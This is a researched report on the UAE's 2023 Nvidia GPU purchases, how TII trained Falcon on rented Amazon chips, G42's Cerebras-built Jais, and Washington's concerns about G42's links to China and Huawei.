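# The UAE's 2023 purchases of Nvidia chips for Falcon and national AI

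## The August 2023 report: buyers, chips and numbers

On 14 August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were buying thousands of Nvidia chips for training artificial intelligence. Nvidia, an American company, then held about 95 per cent of the market for such chips. The UAE had already won some notice that year with Falcon, a family of language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text and can then produce text) that a state institute in Abu Dhabi had built and let anyone download. The country now seemed to be buying the hardware to build more. The newspaper gave much less detail about the UAE's purchases, however, than many retellings suggest.

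The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. Most of the calculations in training a language model can run that way. Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU in 2020 was the A100. The H100, which succeeded it in 2022, is up to three times as fast, according to Middle East AI News' *Core42's HPC systems ranked 1 & 2 in the Middle East*. Both were hard to get in 2023, so even a promise of supply was valuable. *Race is on for AI chips as nations seek tech supremacy* (Merani, 2023) described a huge shortage and long waiting lists, with governments now among the customers. Britain was reportedly planning to spend up to £100 million. The trade site DatacenterDynamics noted that Chinese technology companies wanted $5 billion worth, though US export rules limited them to pared-back versions.

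Two Abu Dhabi organisations, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and G42, could plausibly have been the buyer. TII, which develops Falcon, does applied research for the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia partners with Abu Dhabi's TII for AI and robotics research hub* (2025). The council spent millions of dollars on language models in 2023, according to *Faisal Al Bannai*, TIME's profile of its secretary general. G42 is an AI and cloud company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Its businesses include Core42, which runs cloud computing, and Khazna, which develops data centres. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes G42 as the country's "national champion" in AI.

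### What the newspaper reported

The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, and Nvidia declined to comment, according to *Saudi, UAE snap up thousands of Nvidia chips*, a summary on Investing.com. The newspaper reported that the UAE had "secured access to" thousands of Nvidia chips, whereas a person it cited at a UAE industrial development bureau said the government had purchased a new batch.

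"Secured access" could describe a completed purchase, an order waiting in Nvidia's queue, or a contract to rent time on chips that a cloud company owns. "Purchased" is more definite, and "new" implies that the government had bought some before. But the person at the bureau did not say how many chips were in the batch, so it could have been all of the "thousands", part of them, or an addition to them. The purchase also doesn't show that the chips had arrived. Merani recounts that later that August, Nvidia disclosed new US restrictions on its sales to the Middle East.

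The Financial Times gave no total, chip model, price, supplier or delivery date for the UAE's purchases, and it did not name G42 as a buyer. Its reporting on Saudi Arabia was far more specific.

| | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (Kaust) | "The government" |
| Quantity | At least 3,000 | "Thousands" |
| Model | H100 | Not given |
| Price | About $40,000 each, or $120 million in all | Not given |
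| Delivery | By the end of 2023 | Not given |

Because the Financial Times covered both countries in one story, later reports have tended to apply the Saudi numbers to the UAE. CoinGeek's *Saudi Arabia, UAE compete to buy Nvidia chip* said the UAE was "matching Saudi Arabia's order" of 3,000, which the Financial Times did not report. TechSpot wrote that the two countries were buying thousands of Nvidia chips "including the H100", which is true of the Saudi order but unknown for the Emirati one. DatacenterDynamics first said both had "bought" thousands of GPUs, then went back to "secured" for the UAE a few lines later. Economy Middle East's *Saudi and UAE snap up Nvidia AI chips* misprinted the one firm Emirati number, the Financial Times's figure of 384 A100s for training Falcon, as "34 A00" chips. Any count or price for the UAE's purchase that is based on the August coverage is probably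 Kaust's.

It is also unclear whether the 3,000 H100s reported for Saudi Arabia were meant for Shaheen III, a supercomputer that Kaust was building. DatacenterDynamics listed them separately from the machine, which it said would use 700 Grace Hoppers (an Nvidia part that joins an H100 to a general-purpose processor). TechSpot treated the 3,000 as chips for Shaheen III. In October, Merani quoted a consultant, Carrington Malin, who put the machine's eventual size at 2,800 Grace Hoppers. PROCESS Worldwide's *Introducing Middle East's Most Powerful Supercomputer*, on the rankings of November 2025, gives the same number. Since 2,800 is close to 3,000, the Financial Times's sources may have been counting the same chips, though this is a guess. It can at least be checked against a known machine, while the UAE's "thousands" of chips have not been linked to one.

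### Evidence for purchases by G42 and TII

No public contract, filing or company statement identifies G42 or TII as the buyer of the chips in the Financial Times's story. There is evidence, some of it quite specific, that both owned Nvidia hardware around that time, but none of it fully supports the story's claims.

The most direct statement about G42's purchases came in October 2023 from Andrew Jackson, the head of its subsidiary Inception. "We have been their largest customer in the region," Jackson told Merani, referring to Nvidia. He gave no number or date, and he was explaining why the company was "doubling down" on a rival chipmaker, Cerebras. Older purchases could have made G42 Nvidia's largest customer in the region. G42's machine Artemis ranked 129th on the June 2024 edition of TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and it ran on Nvidia's V100, the generation before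 the A100. Its listed core count implies roughly 1,300 V100s.

The evidence for TII is better dated. TOP500 lists a "Dhabi Supercomputer" at the institute, supplied by Hewlett Packard Enterprise and using A100s, and gives its year as 2023. The list does not give the number of GPUs, but the core count allows an estimate. TOP500 counts both CPU cores and the 108 core-like units in each A100. If each server holds two 64-core CPUs and eight A100s, a common layout, it contributes 128 + 864 = 992 cores. The machine's 39,680 cores would then correspond to exactly 40 servers and 320 A100s.

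So TII very probably had a few hundred Nvidia GPUs of its own in 2023. There were certainly not thousands of them. TII got them inside another company's servers, as customers can acquire Nvidia chips without ordering from Nvidia. They might be the "new batch" or the one before it, because TOP500 does not record when TII placed the order.

H100s appear later, with the same kind of estimate giving about 1,270 in a Core42 machine that TOP500 dates to 2024 and 440 in a TII machine it dates to 2025. Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (2024) reported that in September 2024 G42 was "only just beginning" to deploy a batch of Nvidia chips that included a sizable order of H100s, after US approval earlier that year. That timing fits a 2023 order that had waited for permission and a 2024 order equally well.

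One other figure does suggest GPUs in the thousands. In October 2024, G42 executive Talal Al Kaissi said the company had five exaflops of processing power in the UAE, or five billion billion calculations a second, according to Semafor's *G42’s US compute 4x higher than in the UAE* (2024). An A100 peaks at about 312 trillion calculations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. If Al Kaissi was using that measure, five exaflops would equal about 16,000 A100s or 5,000 H100s. But Semafor did not specify the arithmetic or the mix of chips, and G42 could have acquired the chips at any time up to that month.

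The absence of a matching machine from public lists is weak evidence either way. Owners choose whether to submit their systems to TOP500, and many commercial operators never do. The broader dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. A cluster of several thousand GPUs in Abu Dhabi could easily be missing from both.

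### How large an order of "thousands" would be

There is no total for the UAE's purchases, but if it bought 5,000 H100s at the $40,000 each that the Financial Times gave for the Saudi chips, they would have cost $200 million. Nvidia was expected to ship about 550,000 H100s worldwide in 2023, most of them to American technology companies, so the UAE's share would be about 0.9 per cent. Kaust's 3,000 chips would be just over 0.5 per cent. Even 9,999 chips, roughly the upper limit of "thousands", would be less than 2 per cent. A year later, the American company xAI switched on a supercomputer with 100,000 H100s.

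The same 5,000 chips would be a tiny part of Nvidia's sales, but they would change what an institute like TII could attempt. Up to then, TII had trained Falcon on 384 A100s over about two months. If one H100 counts as three A100s, 5,000 H100s have the computing power of 15,000 A100s, or 39 times what TII used for Falcon. On paper, that would cut the training time to about a day and a half, though large clusters lose some speed because the chips have to keep exchanging results. In practice, a laboratory with that much hardware would train bigger models, or several at once, and also serve them to users.

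These estimates assume the chips were H100s. If they were A100s, the computing power would be about two thirds lower, and the $40,000 price would not apply.

### Why the UAE wanted its own chips

One of the Financial Times's unnamed sources explained the purchases by saying that the UAE had decided to own and control its computing power and not to depend on the Chinese or the Americans. The source added that the country had the capital and energy to do this and was attracting talent from abroad.

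Semafor partly attributes the UAE's decision to buy chips, rather than rent them from cloud companies, to the US Cloud Act of 2018. The law requires companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to hand over customer data that a court subpoenas in a criminal investigation, even if the data is stored abroad. China's data laws have a similar reach. The UAE, which is building a national DNA database of its citizens, saw these laws as a loss of control over its information. A data centre in Abu Dhabi does not solve that problem if an American cloud company runs it. TII made a related pitch for Falcon in its launch statement, carried by Zawya, saying that the model would advance the UAE's "sovereign capabilities" and that companies and governments could run it on their own premises to keep their data private.

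The UAE had the money and energy to pursue AI. The CSIS researchers found no published total for Emirati spending on AI, but they estimated it at tens of billions of dollars at least, and possibly the low hundreds of billions. The country has four nuclear reactors, and in 2023 its government announced a $54 billion package to triple its supply of renewable energy. Skilled people were scarcer. Faisal Al Bannai, the head of the council that oversees TII, told TIME that he released the Falcon models free of charge, expecting them to bolster the UAE's credibility and attract talent.

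It is hard to see how buying the chips could have made the UAE independent of the United States. The country controlled the GPUs it already owned, but for more it still depended on Nvidia, an American company subject to US export law and the only supplier with enough of the chips that developers preferred. Malin, the consultant whom Merani interviewed, thought that access to AI chips might come "to look a lot like oil", but with the UAE as a buyer. Emirati officials seem to have accepted this dependence fairly quickly. In late 2024 a senior government strategist told the CSIS researchers, "We put all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S."

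## What the chips were for: Falcon, cloud services and G42's models

TII trained its 2023 Falcon models on chips rented from Amazon, rather than on the Nvidia chips the UAE bought. The purchase and the models are easy to link because the Financial Times covered both in the same story, about three weeks before TII released Falcon-180B, by far its largest model, on 6 September 2023.

### Renting from Amazon

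TII researchers Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) report in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* that they began training in December 2022, eight months before the Financial Times's story. To save money, they used clusters on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, instead of what they call "expensive dedicated HPC resources", meaning purpose-built supercomputers.

Almazrouei describes how the rental worked in *Technology Innovation Institute trains the state-of-the-art Falcon LLM 40B foundation model*, a post on Amazon's website from about June 2023. Amazon charged by the second for temporary clusters, so TII paid nothing between jobs. TII had rented up to 384 A100s for Falcon-40B, and by the time of the post it was using 3,136 for its next model.

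So TII was already renting thousands of Nvidia chips that summer. These may account for some of the "thousands" in the Financial Times report, but they don't explain the purchase the newspaper also reported.

TII also saved money by choosing the A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory over the 80-gigabyte version and accepting connections of 50 gigabits a second per GPU, a quarter of the speed in the best installations. Slow connections are a problem because a model the size of Falcon-180B doesn't fit on one GPU. TII trained 64 copies of it side by side, each spread over 64 GPUs, and all the GPUs had to keep exchanging results. The team wrote its own software, Gigatron, to cope with the slow connections.

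Renting also had drawbacks. Amazon assigned a new, anonymous set of machines whenever a training run restarted, so the team could not keep a list of suspect ones. Amazon also did not disclose how it had wired the machines together, so the researchers had to infer the layout by measuring connection speeds. Owning the machines would have made this work easier, but TII evidently thought the savings from renting were worth the trouble.

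The roughly 320 A100s that TII very probably owned in 2023 could have helped with preliminary work. Almazrouei and colleagues tested their design on small models, each of which needed 32 to 64 A100s for a night or a few days. Some of those tests may have run on TII's own machine, but that is only a guess. The machine was far too small to train Falcon-180B, which would have taken it about 870 days by the method below.

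### How much computing Falcon took

As a rule of thumb, the number of calculations needed to train a language model is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, making a prediction takes two calculations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

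Falcon-40B has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (40 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 2.4 × 10^23 calculations. A petaflop-day is the work done in one day at a million billion calculations a second, or about 8.64 × 10^19 calculations. The estimate is therefore 2,778 petaflop-days, and Almazrouei and colleagues report 2,800. For Falcon-180B, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the rule gives 43,750 petaflop-days, and the reported figure is 43,500.

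Training time also depends on the number of chips and how close they get to their peak speed. An A100's peak is 312 teraflops (trillion calculations a second), but GPUs are often idle until data or results from other GPUs arrive. If they average 50 per cent of their peak, 384 A100s deliver about 60 petaflops and complete 2,800 petaflop-days of work in 47 days. At the same rate, the 4,096 A100s that TII used for Falcon-180B deliver 639 petaflops and would train that model in 68 days.

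| | Falcon-7B | Falcon-40B | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, in tokens | 1.5 trillion | 1 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| A100s rented | 384 | 384 | Up to 4,096 |
| Reported compute, in petaflop-days | 730 | 2,800 | 43,500 |
| Compute by the rule of thumb | 729 | 2,778 | 43,750 |
| Estimated time on those A100s | 12 days | 47 days | 68 days |
| Estimated time on 3,000 H100s | Half a day | 2 days | 31 days |

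Assuming 50 per cent of peak performance is reasonable, if slightly generous. In a test on 256 GPUs in late 2022, TII reached 166 teraflops per A100, or 53 per cent of peak, according to Almazrouei. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) assumes 55 per cent in similar estimates for Brazil and Mexico. But according to TII's notes on Falcon-40B, training took two months, which works out at about 39 per cent, including stoppages.

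Weights & Biases' *Falcon 180B* reports that training Falcon-180B took about 7 million GPU-hours. That equals 71 days on 4,096 GPUs, close to the estimate of 68 days. Training must have taken somewhat longer, because TII did not have all 4,096 GPUs from the start. With 3,136 GPUs, it would have taken about 89 days at the same efficiency.

The last row of the table uses 3,000 H100s, the number reported for Saudi Arabia. It counts each H100 as three A100s, as before, and assumes 50 per cent of peak and no breakdowns. At the efficiency TII achieved with Falcon-40B, training Falcon-180B would take about 40 days instead of 31. Some published figures for the H100 would suggest a much shorter time. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, for example, gives its peak as 2,000 teraflops, but that is for less precise 8-bit arithmetic, and TII trained Falcon in 16-bit.

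In 2023, an owner of 3,000 H100s could have trained a model like Falcon-180B in about a month. But those chips would have had only about twice the computing power that TII was already renting, and more training of the same kind was probably not the best use for them. Falcon-180B took more than 15 times as much compute as Falcon-40B, but its average score on TII's set of tests was 70.3, compared with 67.1 for Falcon-40B.

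### Applications and cloud services

The source at the industrial development bureau told the Financial Times that the UAE government bought its new batch of chips "to prepare for more LLM-related applications and cloud services". The newspaper's text also appears in Today in the Markets' *Saudi Arabia and UAE race to buy Nvidia chips*. LLMs are large language models. An application might be a chatbot for a government department, while a cloud service rents out computing power to other organisations. Either could involve some training, but much of the work would be running finished models for users.

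Running Falcon-180B takes two bytes of memory for each parameter, or 360 gigabytes before it processes any text. TII's *falcon 180B*, the model's information page, recommends at least 400 gigabytes, or in practice about eight 80-gigabyte A100s. These eight GPUs hold a single copy of the model, which can serve a limited number of people at once. Three thousand H100s with 80 gigabytes each could hold 375 copies.

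Running a finished model also takes many calculations. It does about two per parameter for each token it handles, a third of what training requires per token. After handling 10.5 trillion tokens for users, Falcon-180B would have used as much compute serving them as TII used to train it. A popular service could reach that total, and it would keep needing compute for as long as people used the model.

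Renting GPUs by the second suited TII well because it needed thousands of them for a few months and could then hand them back. A government service, however, has to be available every day, and if its chips are busy most of the time, the rental payments can eventually exceed the cost of buying and running them.

Secrecy is another reason to keep the chips at home. About 84 per cent of Falcon's training text came from the public web, and TII gave away the finished models, so Amazon's machines held little that the UAE needed to hide. But officials who use a model send it new material with every question, perhaps including medical records or draft policies. Semafor gave worry about American and Chinese data laws as one reason for the UAE to buy chips, and that worry applies much more strongly to this material than to public web text.

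The Financial Times also reported that representatives of funds linked to Gulf states had offered Western AI start-ups computing resources in return for code and expertise. The chief executives of two European companies said they had turned down such offers. The newspaper did not name the funds or their countries, so it is unclear whether the offers were part of the UAE's plan.

### G42's machines in California

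G42 was also getting a great deal of computing power without Nvidia. On 20 July 2023, less than a month before the Financial Times's story, Cerebras (2023) and G42 announced Condor Galaxy, a planned network of nine supercomputers. Cerebras is an American company that makes very large processors, each of which replaces many GPUs. The first machine contained 64 Cerebras systems and had a peak of 4 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. This equals the combined peak of about 12,800 A100s, although peak figures are a poor guide to how quickly such different designs train a model.

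DatacenterDynamics put the deal at about $900 million, which seems to be the price of the whole Condor Galaxy network. Shilov (2023), in *Cerebras to Enable 'Condor Galaxy' Network of AI Supercomputers*, put the project's total cost at more than $900 million. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems debuts powerful Condor Galaxy supercomputer to rival Nvidia* (2023) put the cost of the first machine at more than $100 million, roughly what Kaust's 3,000 H100s were reportedly worth.

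The first three machines were to be in the United States and the other six elsewhere. Cerebras ran the first one in a rented data centre in Santa Clara, California. The company said operating it under US law would prevent "adversary states" from using it. G42 and its cloud customers could train models on the machine from abroad but had no physical control over it, whereas the Financial Times's source said the UAE wanted to "own and control" computing power.

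G42 used the first Condor Galaxy machine for Jais, an Arabic and English language model that its subsidiary Inception built with Cerebras and Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. *Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports that all the training took place on that machine and that the final runs used 16 of its 64 systems. The UAE's best-known Arabic model of 2023 was therefore trained without the Nvidia chips in the news that August.

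More chips would not have helped Jais much. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 395 billion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took about 357 petaflop-days, an eighth of the compute for Falcon-40B. Sahu and colleagues were short of Arabic text. They had 72 billion tokens, including 18 billion machine-translated from English, and estimated that this was enough for a model of only 6 or 7 billion parameters. They added English text to make up the difference. In their experiments, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on twice as much English as Arabic did better in Arabic than one with 30 billion parameters trained on no English.

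By the time of *Jais 2* (2026), the developers had 624 billion tokens of Arabic and could train a model with 70 billion parameters from scratch. Training it on about 2.2 trillion tokens in all would have taken roughly 10,700 petaflop-days, a quarter of the figure for Falcon-180B. They again did nearly all of the training on Cerebras hardware, this time on the first two Condor Galaxy machines. They used Nvidia chips, A100s and H100s, only for a last stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying out answers and receiving scores for them. The public chat app for Jais 2 also runs on Cerebras systems. G42 therefore had little need of its Nvidia chips for Jais, though it may have needed them for cloud customers and other projects.

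### Falcon after 2023

Falcon was among the leading open models of 2023. In May, Falcon-40B topped the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Falcon-180B did the same in September. TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World's Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023) ranked Falcon-180B just behind OpenAI's GPT-4 and level with Google's PaLM 2 Large. In another TII comparison, Almazrouei and colleagues wrote slightly more cautiously that it "nears" the Google model.

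The institute has since turned to much smaller models. Models in its Falcon-H1 family have between 0.5 and 34 billion parameters, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *TII Falcon-H1 models now available on Amazon Bedrock Marketplace*, and their main selling point is efficiency. The smallest is supposed to perform about as well as a typical 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, and one with 1.5 billion is supposed to rival leading models of 7 to 10 billion. These comparisons are all with other small models, so they are not evidence that Falcon is still close to the best in the world, as TII could plausibly say it was in 2023.

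Whether TII rented or owned the hardware for these later models is harder to tell. It still trains on GPUs. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports how much GPU memory and training time new software saves on the 7-billion-parameter version of Falcon-H1. TII could more easily train models of this size on its own hardware. Its machine that TOP500 dates to 2025, with an estimated 440 H100s, could repeat the training of Falcon-40B in about two weeks, but would need seven months for Falcon-180B.

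*Falcon-H1R* also concerns test-time scaling, a newer way to use chips. A model gives better answers by doing more computing on each question, typically writing out a long chain of reasoning. Even a small model that works this way can need a lot of hardware once many people use it.

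## Why Washington worried about G42 and China

When TII rented GPUs from Amazon and G42 trained Jais in California, American companies ran the machines. The US government had much less control over chips that an Emirati company owned in Abu Dhabi, and G42 had spent years doing business with China. According to The Washington Institute's *G42 and China-UAE-US Triangle*, White House officials reportedly raised this with Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, in June 2023. That was two months before the Financial Times reported the UAE's purchases.

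The main fear was diversion, the passing of controlled chips, or remote use of them, to someone who could not lawfully obtain them. Critics of G42 also worried about the theft of American AI models and about what the UAE itself might do with the technology.

### What could go wrong

In the simplest kind of diversion, a company imports chips lawfully, then resells some or ships them to an affiliate in China. The chips take up little space, since 3,000 H100s fit in 375 servers. Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican who chaired a House committee on China, wrote in January 2024 that American companies' hardware and software were "at significant risk for diversion to G42's PRC-based affiliates", BSS reported. An inspector can at least catch this kind of diversion by counting the servers, and CSIS lists inspections among the US licence conditions that G42 has to meet.

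Counting servers does not prevent remote use. A Chinese company could rent time in an Abu Dhabi data centre, send its training text over the internet, train a model there and download the result without a chip leaving the building. Downloading a model the size of Falcon-180B would take 48 minutes at one gigabit a second.

A Chinese company could also rent chips through a subsidiary or an intermediary in another country, so the data centre has to find out who ultimately owns each customer and monitor how they use the chips. US export controls mostly covered shipments of goods until November 2026, when the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule on remote access through data centres in third countries. The rule requires a licence for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with a parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues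 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Theft of model weights is a separate problem. The weights, which are most of a model's parameters, are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files gets the model without paying to train it. This matters little for Falcon, whose weights TII gives away, but a great deal for the closed models of American companies such as OpenAI, which agreed in October 2023 to let G42 deploy its technology in the region. If the weights of such a model were on a server in Abu Dhabi, a thief might reach them through a backdoor hidden in Chinese-made equipment or with an employee's help. Engineers who work alongside an American company can also pick up know-how that isn't stored in any file.

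The UAE could also use its own chips for surveillance, which would not count as diversion and which keeping China out would not prevent. The GPUs that run a chatbot can also run software that recognises faces or sorts through intercepted messages. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a technology watchdog at the University of Toronto, raised the issue in late 2023 with The Wire China, a news magazine. "Is that capability being used for dual purposes," he asked, "both for the company and for intelligence purposes?"

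G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had previously run a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati surveillance firm. According to a Reuters investigation, DarkMatter hired former American intelligence officials to develop a system later used against opponents of the UAE government. Xiao and G42 were also involved in creating ToTok, an app that the New York Times found the government was using to spy on millions of phones. At a police conference in 2023, the chief technology officer of Presight, a G42 company, called law enforcement "our main pillar".

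None of this ties the chips reported in August 2023 to surveillance. Microsoft's later agreement with G42 reportedly bans using its services or AI chips for surveillance, but it is hard to see how Microsoft would enforce the ban against a company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

### Known ties and alleged transfers

Much of G42's business with China is publicly documented. The Wire China searched corporate filings and found two G42 subsidiaries in China. Both were run by G42's chief investment officer, a former chief operating officer of the Chinese AI firm Yitu. The United States sanctioned Yitu in 2019 for allegedly helping to surveil Uyghurs. In 2023, G42 set up a $10 billion fund, 42X, which had a Shanghai office and took a $100 million stake in ByteDance, TikTok's owner. G42 had also formed a joint venture with Sinopharm to make Covid vaccines and planned a testing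 laboratory with the genomics company BGI.

G42's ties to Huawei mattered more for the chip purchases. The Chinese telecommunications company, which US officials accuse of close ties to China's military, had supplied G42 with servers and other data-centre equipment, according to *'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023). Huawei denies being tied to China's ruling party. US officials wanted to keep G42 from installing restricted American chips alongside Huawei hardware.

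These ties show that a channel to China existed, but not that American technology went through it. The New York Times report of 27 November 2023, which made the government's concerns public, doesn't show this either. According to Gordon (2023), in *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*, the newspaper cited unnamed officials who said that the CIA had issued a classified report on Xiao and that the Biden administration was pressing G42 to break with Huawei and other Chinese companies. The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner* reports that officials feared G42 could be a conduit for advanced technology. This fear was about what might happen, though intelligence officials may have known more than they told the newspaper.

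Gallagher went further in his letter, which Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) dates to 3 January 2024. He asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to its Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need US government permission to obtain American technology. In its summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), his House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused Xiao of running a network of companies that "materially support" China's military and human rights abuses. The committee also linked G42 executives to a Chinese scientist who it alleged had stolen American military-funded research from a California university. The summary does not identify any chip or model that G42 passed to China.

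The most serious allegation of an actual transfer came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei. According to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, China's military then used the technology to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Two sources told the newspaper that it included software for optimising the missiles' flight. It was unclear whether G42 knew about the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law.

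*New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute that wants tighter controls, called G42's involvement "unconfirmed". Neither the brief nor Middle East Eye includes a response from G42. *American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 report by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, describes what G42 supplied as "U.S. technology", but the other two accounts do not say it was American. If the story is true, it is the best evidence that G42's relationship with Huawei could benefit the Chinese military. However, it would not show that Nvidia chips were diverted, and it predates G42's statement that it was cutting ties with Huawei.

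### G42's answers

G42's public position became firmer over about six weeks. Two days after the New York Times report, Xiao told a conference in Abu Dhabi that the company prevented leaks of sensitive information, but conceded that once data or models reach customers, "you don't have that type of control anymore". In December he told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Huawei hardware, saying, "We cannot work with both sides."

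In January 2024 G42 "categorically" denied Gallagher's allegations about its connections to the Chinese government and military, according to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). It called its Chinese partnerships standard practice for a global technology company, and said its strategy since 2022 had been not to engage with Chinese companies in advanced technologies. That is hard to reconcile with the 42X fund's purchase of a stake in ByteDance in 2023, although G42 could reply that a passive shareholding is not a technology partnership. G42 was also still using Huawei equipment when the New York Times published its report, and one of its executives told the newspaper that the company was working with Microsoft to replace it.

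The January 2025 study by CSIS is the most detailed public attempt to test what G42 did next. Its researchers interviewed Emirati officials and executives of G42 and Microsoft, and toured a data centre. The UAE embassy in Washington suggested and helped arrange some of the meetings, and the Emirati government paid for some of the delegation's travel, though not for the research or writing. The researchers therefore saw G42 partly as it chose to present itself, but their conclusions are still fairly sceptical.

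A senior G42 representative said the company had "willingly" sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese technology companies, xFusion and Honor, in November 2023. In February 2024 the 42X fund said it had sold all its holdings in China, and Gallagher welcomed the news. In July, Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) reported that another Abu Dhabi firm, Lunate, had taken over management of 42X, including stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. Lunate is also part of Sheikh Tahnoon's business empire. Bloomberg added that G42 had reached a secret deal with the Biden administration in 2023, which casts doubt on the claim that G42 sold its stakes willingly.

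The CSIS researchers thought the transfer looked "more of a reorganization than true divestment", which seems right. They also point to a Lunate fund that tracks Chinese shares, with Alibaba as its largest holding, but that is weaker evidence because many ordinary investors own such funds. Owning part of ByteDance does not give ByteDance access to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, so the move to Lunate matters mainly because it suggests that G42 may have met an American demand on paper while the same official kept the assets.

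The removal of Chinese hardware is more convincing. G42 told the researchers that it had scrapped equipment worth $1.7–2 billion, including Huawei's. That is 8.5 to 10 times what 5,000 H100s would have cost at the Financial Times's price. A G42 representative admitted that much of the equipment had already lost considerable value, so the actual loss was smaller. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched Huawei equipment being removed and discarded. Microsoft was not a neutral witness, because it had invested $1.5 billion in G42 and wanted the chips approved, but inventing this would have been a considerable risk.

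G42's safeguards address most of the dangers fairly directly. Semafor reported that its new data centres use only Western hardware and keep the computers physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems, so an attacker could not reach the servers through a flaw in a camera. Chinese nationals cannot work there. The company monitors computing levels for signs that a customer is training a very large model, and it hired US defence contractors to try to break in. G42 also told CSIS that it checks customers' identities and looks especially closely at those training the most advanced models.

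The CSIS researchers found the controls at the 21-megawatt site they toured plausible and in line with normal commercial practice, but they could not fully verify them. Commercial security mostly protects against criminals, and a determined state is much harder to stop. The researchers cite RAND, an American research organisation, which found that AI companies and cloud providers in both the United States and the UAE generally fall short of the security needed to protect model weights.

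In 2023 the CIA also sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi to examine G42's leadership, partnerships and security, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of July 2026. Emirati officials learned through the officer what Washington wanted changed, and the operation helped ease suspicions of G42. This is some evidence in the company's favour, since US intelligence agencies reportedly had the missile information by then and presumably took it into account. But the officer helped G42 satisfy Washington as well as assessing it.

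### Other Emirati companies and Huawei

Even if G42 has broken with Huawei completely, other Emirati companies have not. The state-owned telecommunications company e& launched a cloud platform with Huawei in 2022. In February 2024, two months after Xiao's statement, it signed a new agreement with Huawei that covered making its networks and data centres more energy-efficient. As of 2021, e& also owned 40 per cent of Khazna, the G42 company that builds the Microsoft data centres where American chips were to go. G42's "decoupling" therefore seems to cover a rather small part of Emirati companies' ties to Huawei, although e&'s stake in Khazna does not mean that those data centres contain Huawei equipment.

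One Emirati official spoke to CSIS of decoupling from China in an "isolated part of our economy", and another called a complete break "anathema". China is the UAE's largest trading partner, with non-oil trade of about $82 billion in 2023. In June 2026, The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* reported that existing Chinese infrastructure in the Gulf was still running, despite the turn towards American suppliers.

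### Whether to supply the UAE anyway

Supporters of supplying the UAE argue that American chips, sold with conditions, draw the country away from China. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, defended Microsoft's investment in G42 on these grounds in June 2024, calling it a "positive development" because it replaced Huawei (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). G42's conduct supports this argument, since it removed the Huawei equipment when it wanted American technology. Emirati officials also told CSIS that the US lead in AI was the main reason they were willing to decouple.

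Microsoft executives also told CSIS that once the UAE had built its services on American cloud systems, it would find switching to Huawei too difficult. The researchers doubted this. G42 was already working with several chip suppliers and designing its services so that customers would not notice which chips they were using, and a company with enough good engineers can probably make such a switch.

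Supporters of the sales also claim that refusing the UAE would push it towards Beijing. A Microsoft representative said Huawei was trying to exploit the slow American approvals. But supporters argue too that China cannot make nearly as many advanced chips as the UAE wants, which weakens the first claim. If China could not fill the order, the UAE had no alternative supplier, and the United States could wait or ask for more.

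Opponents of the chip sales point out that the UAE says it wants to work with both the United States and China. They see large amounts of compute as a strategic asset, and think it unwise to build it up in a state that may lean toward China in ten years. Washington can refuse to license future shipments, but it cannot easily recover chips that have already been delivered. The United States had already suspended talks on selling the UAE F-35 fighter jets because of its relations with China, according to INSS's *The UAE's G42 Group* (2024). CSIS adds that the UAE could itself become a competitor, although Emirati professionals told its researchers that the country's models performed poorly compared with American ones.

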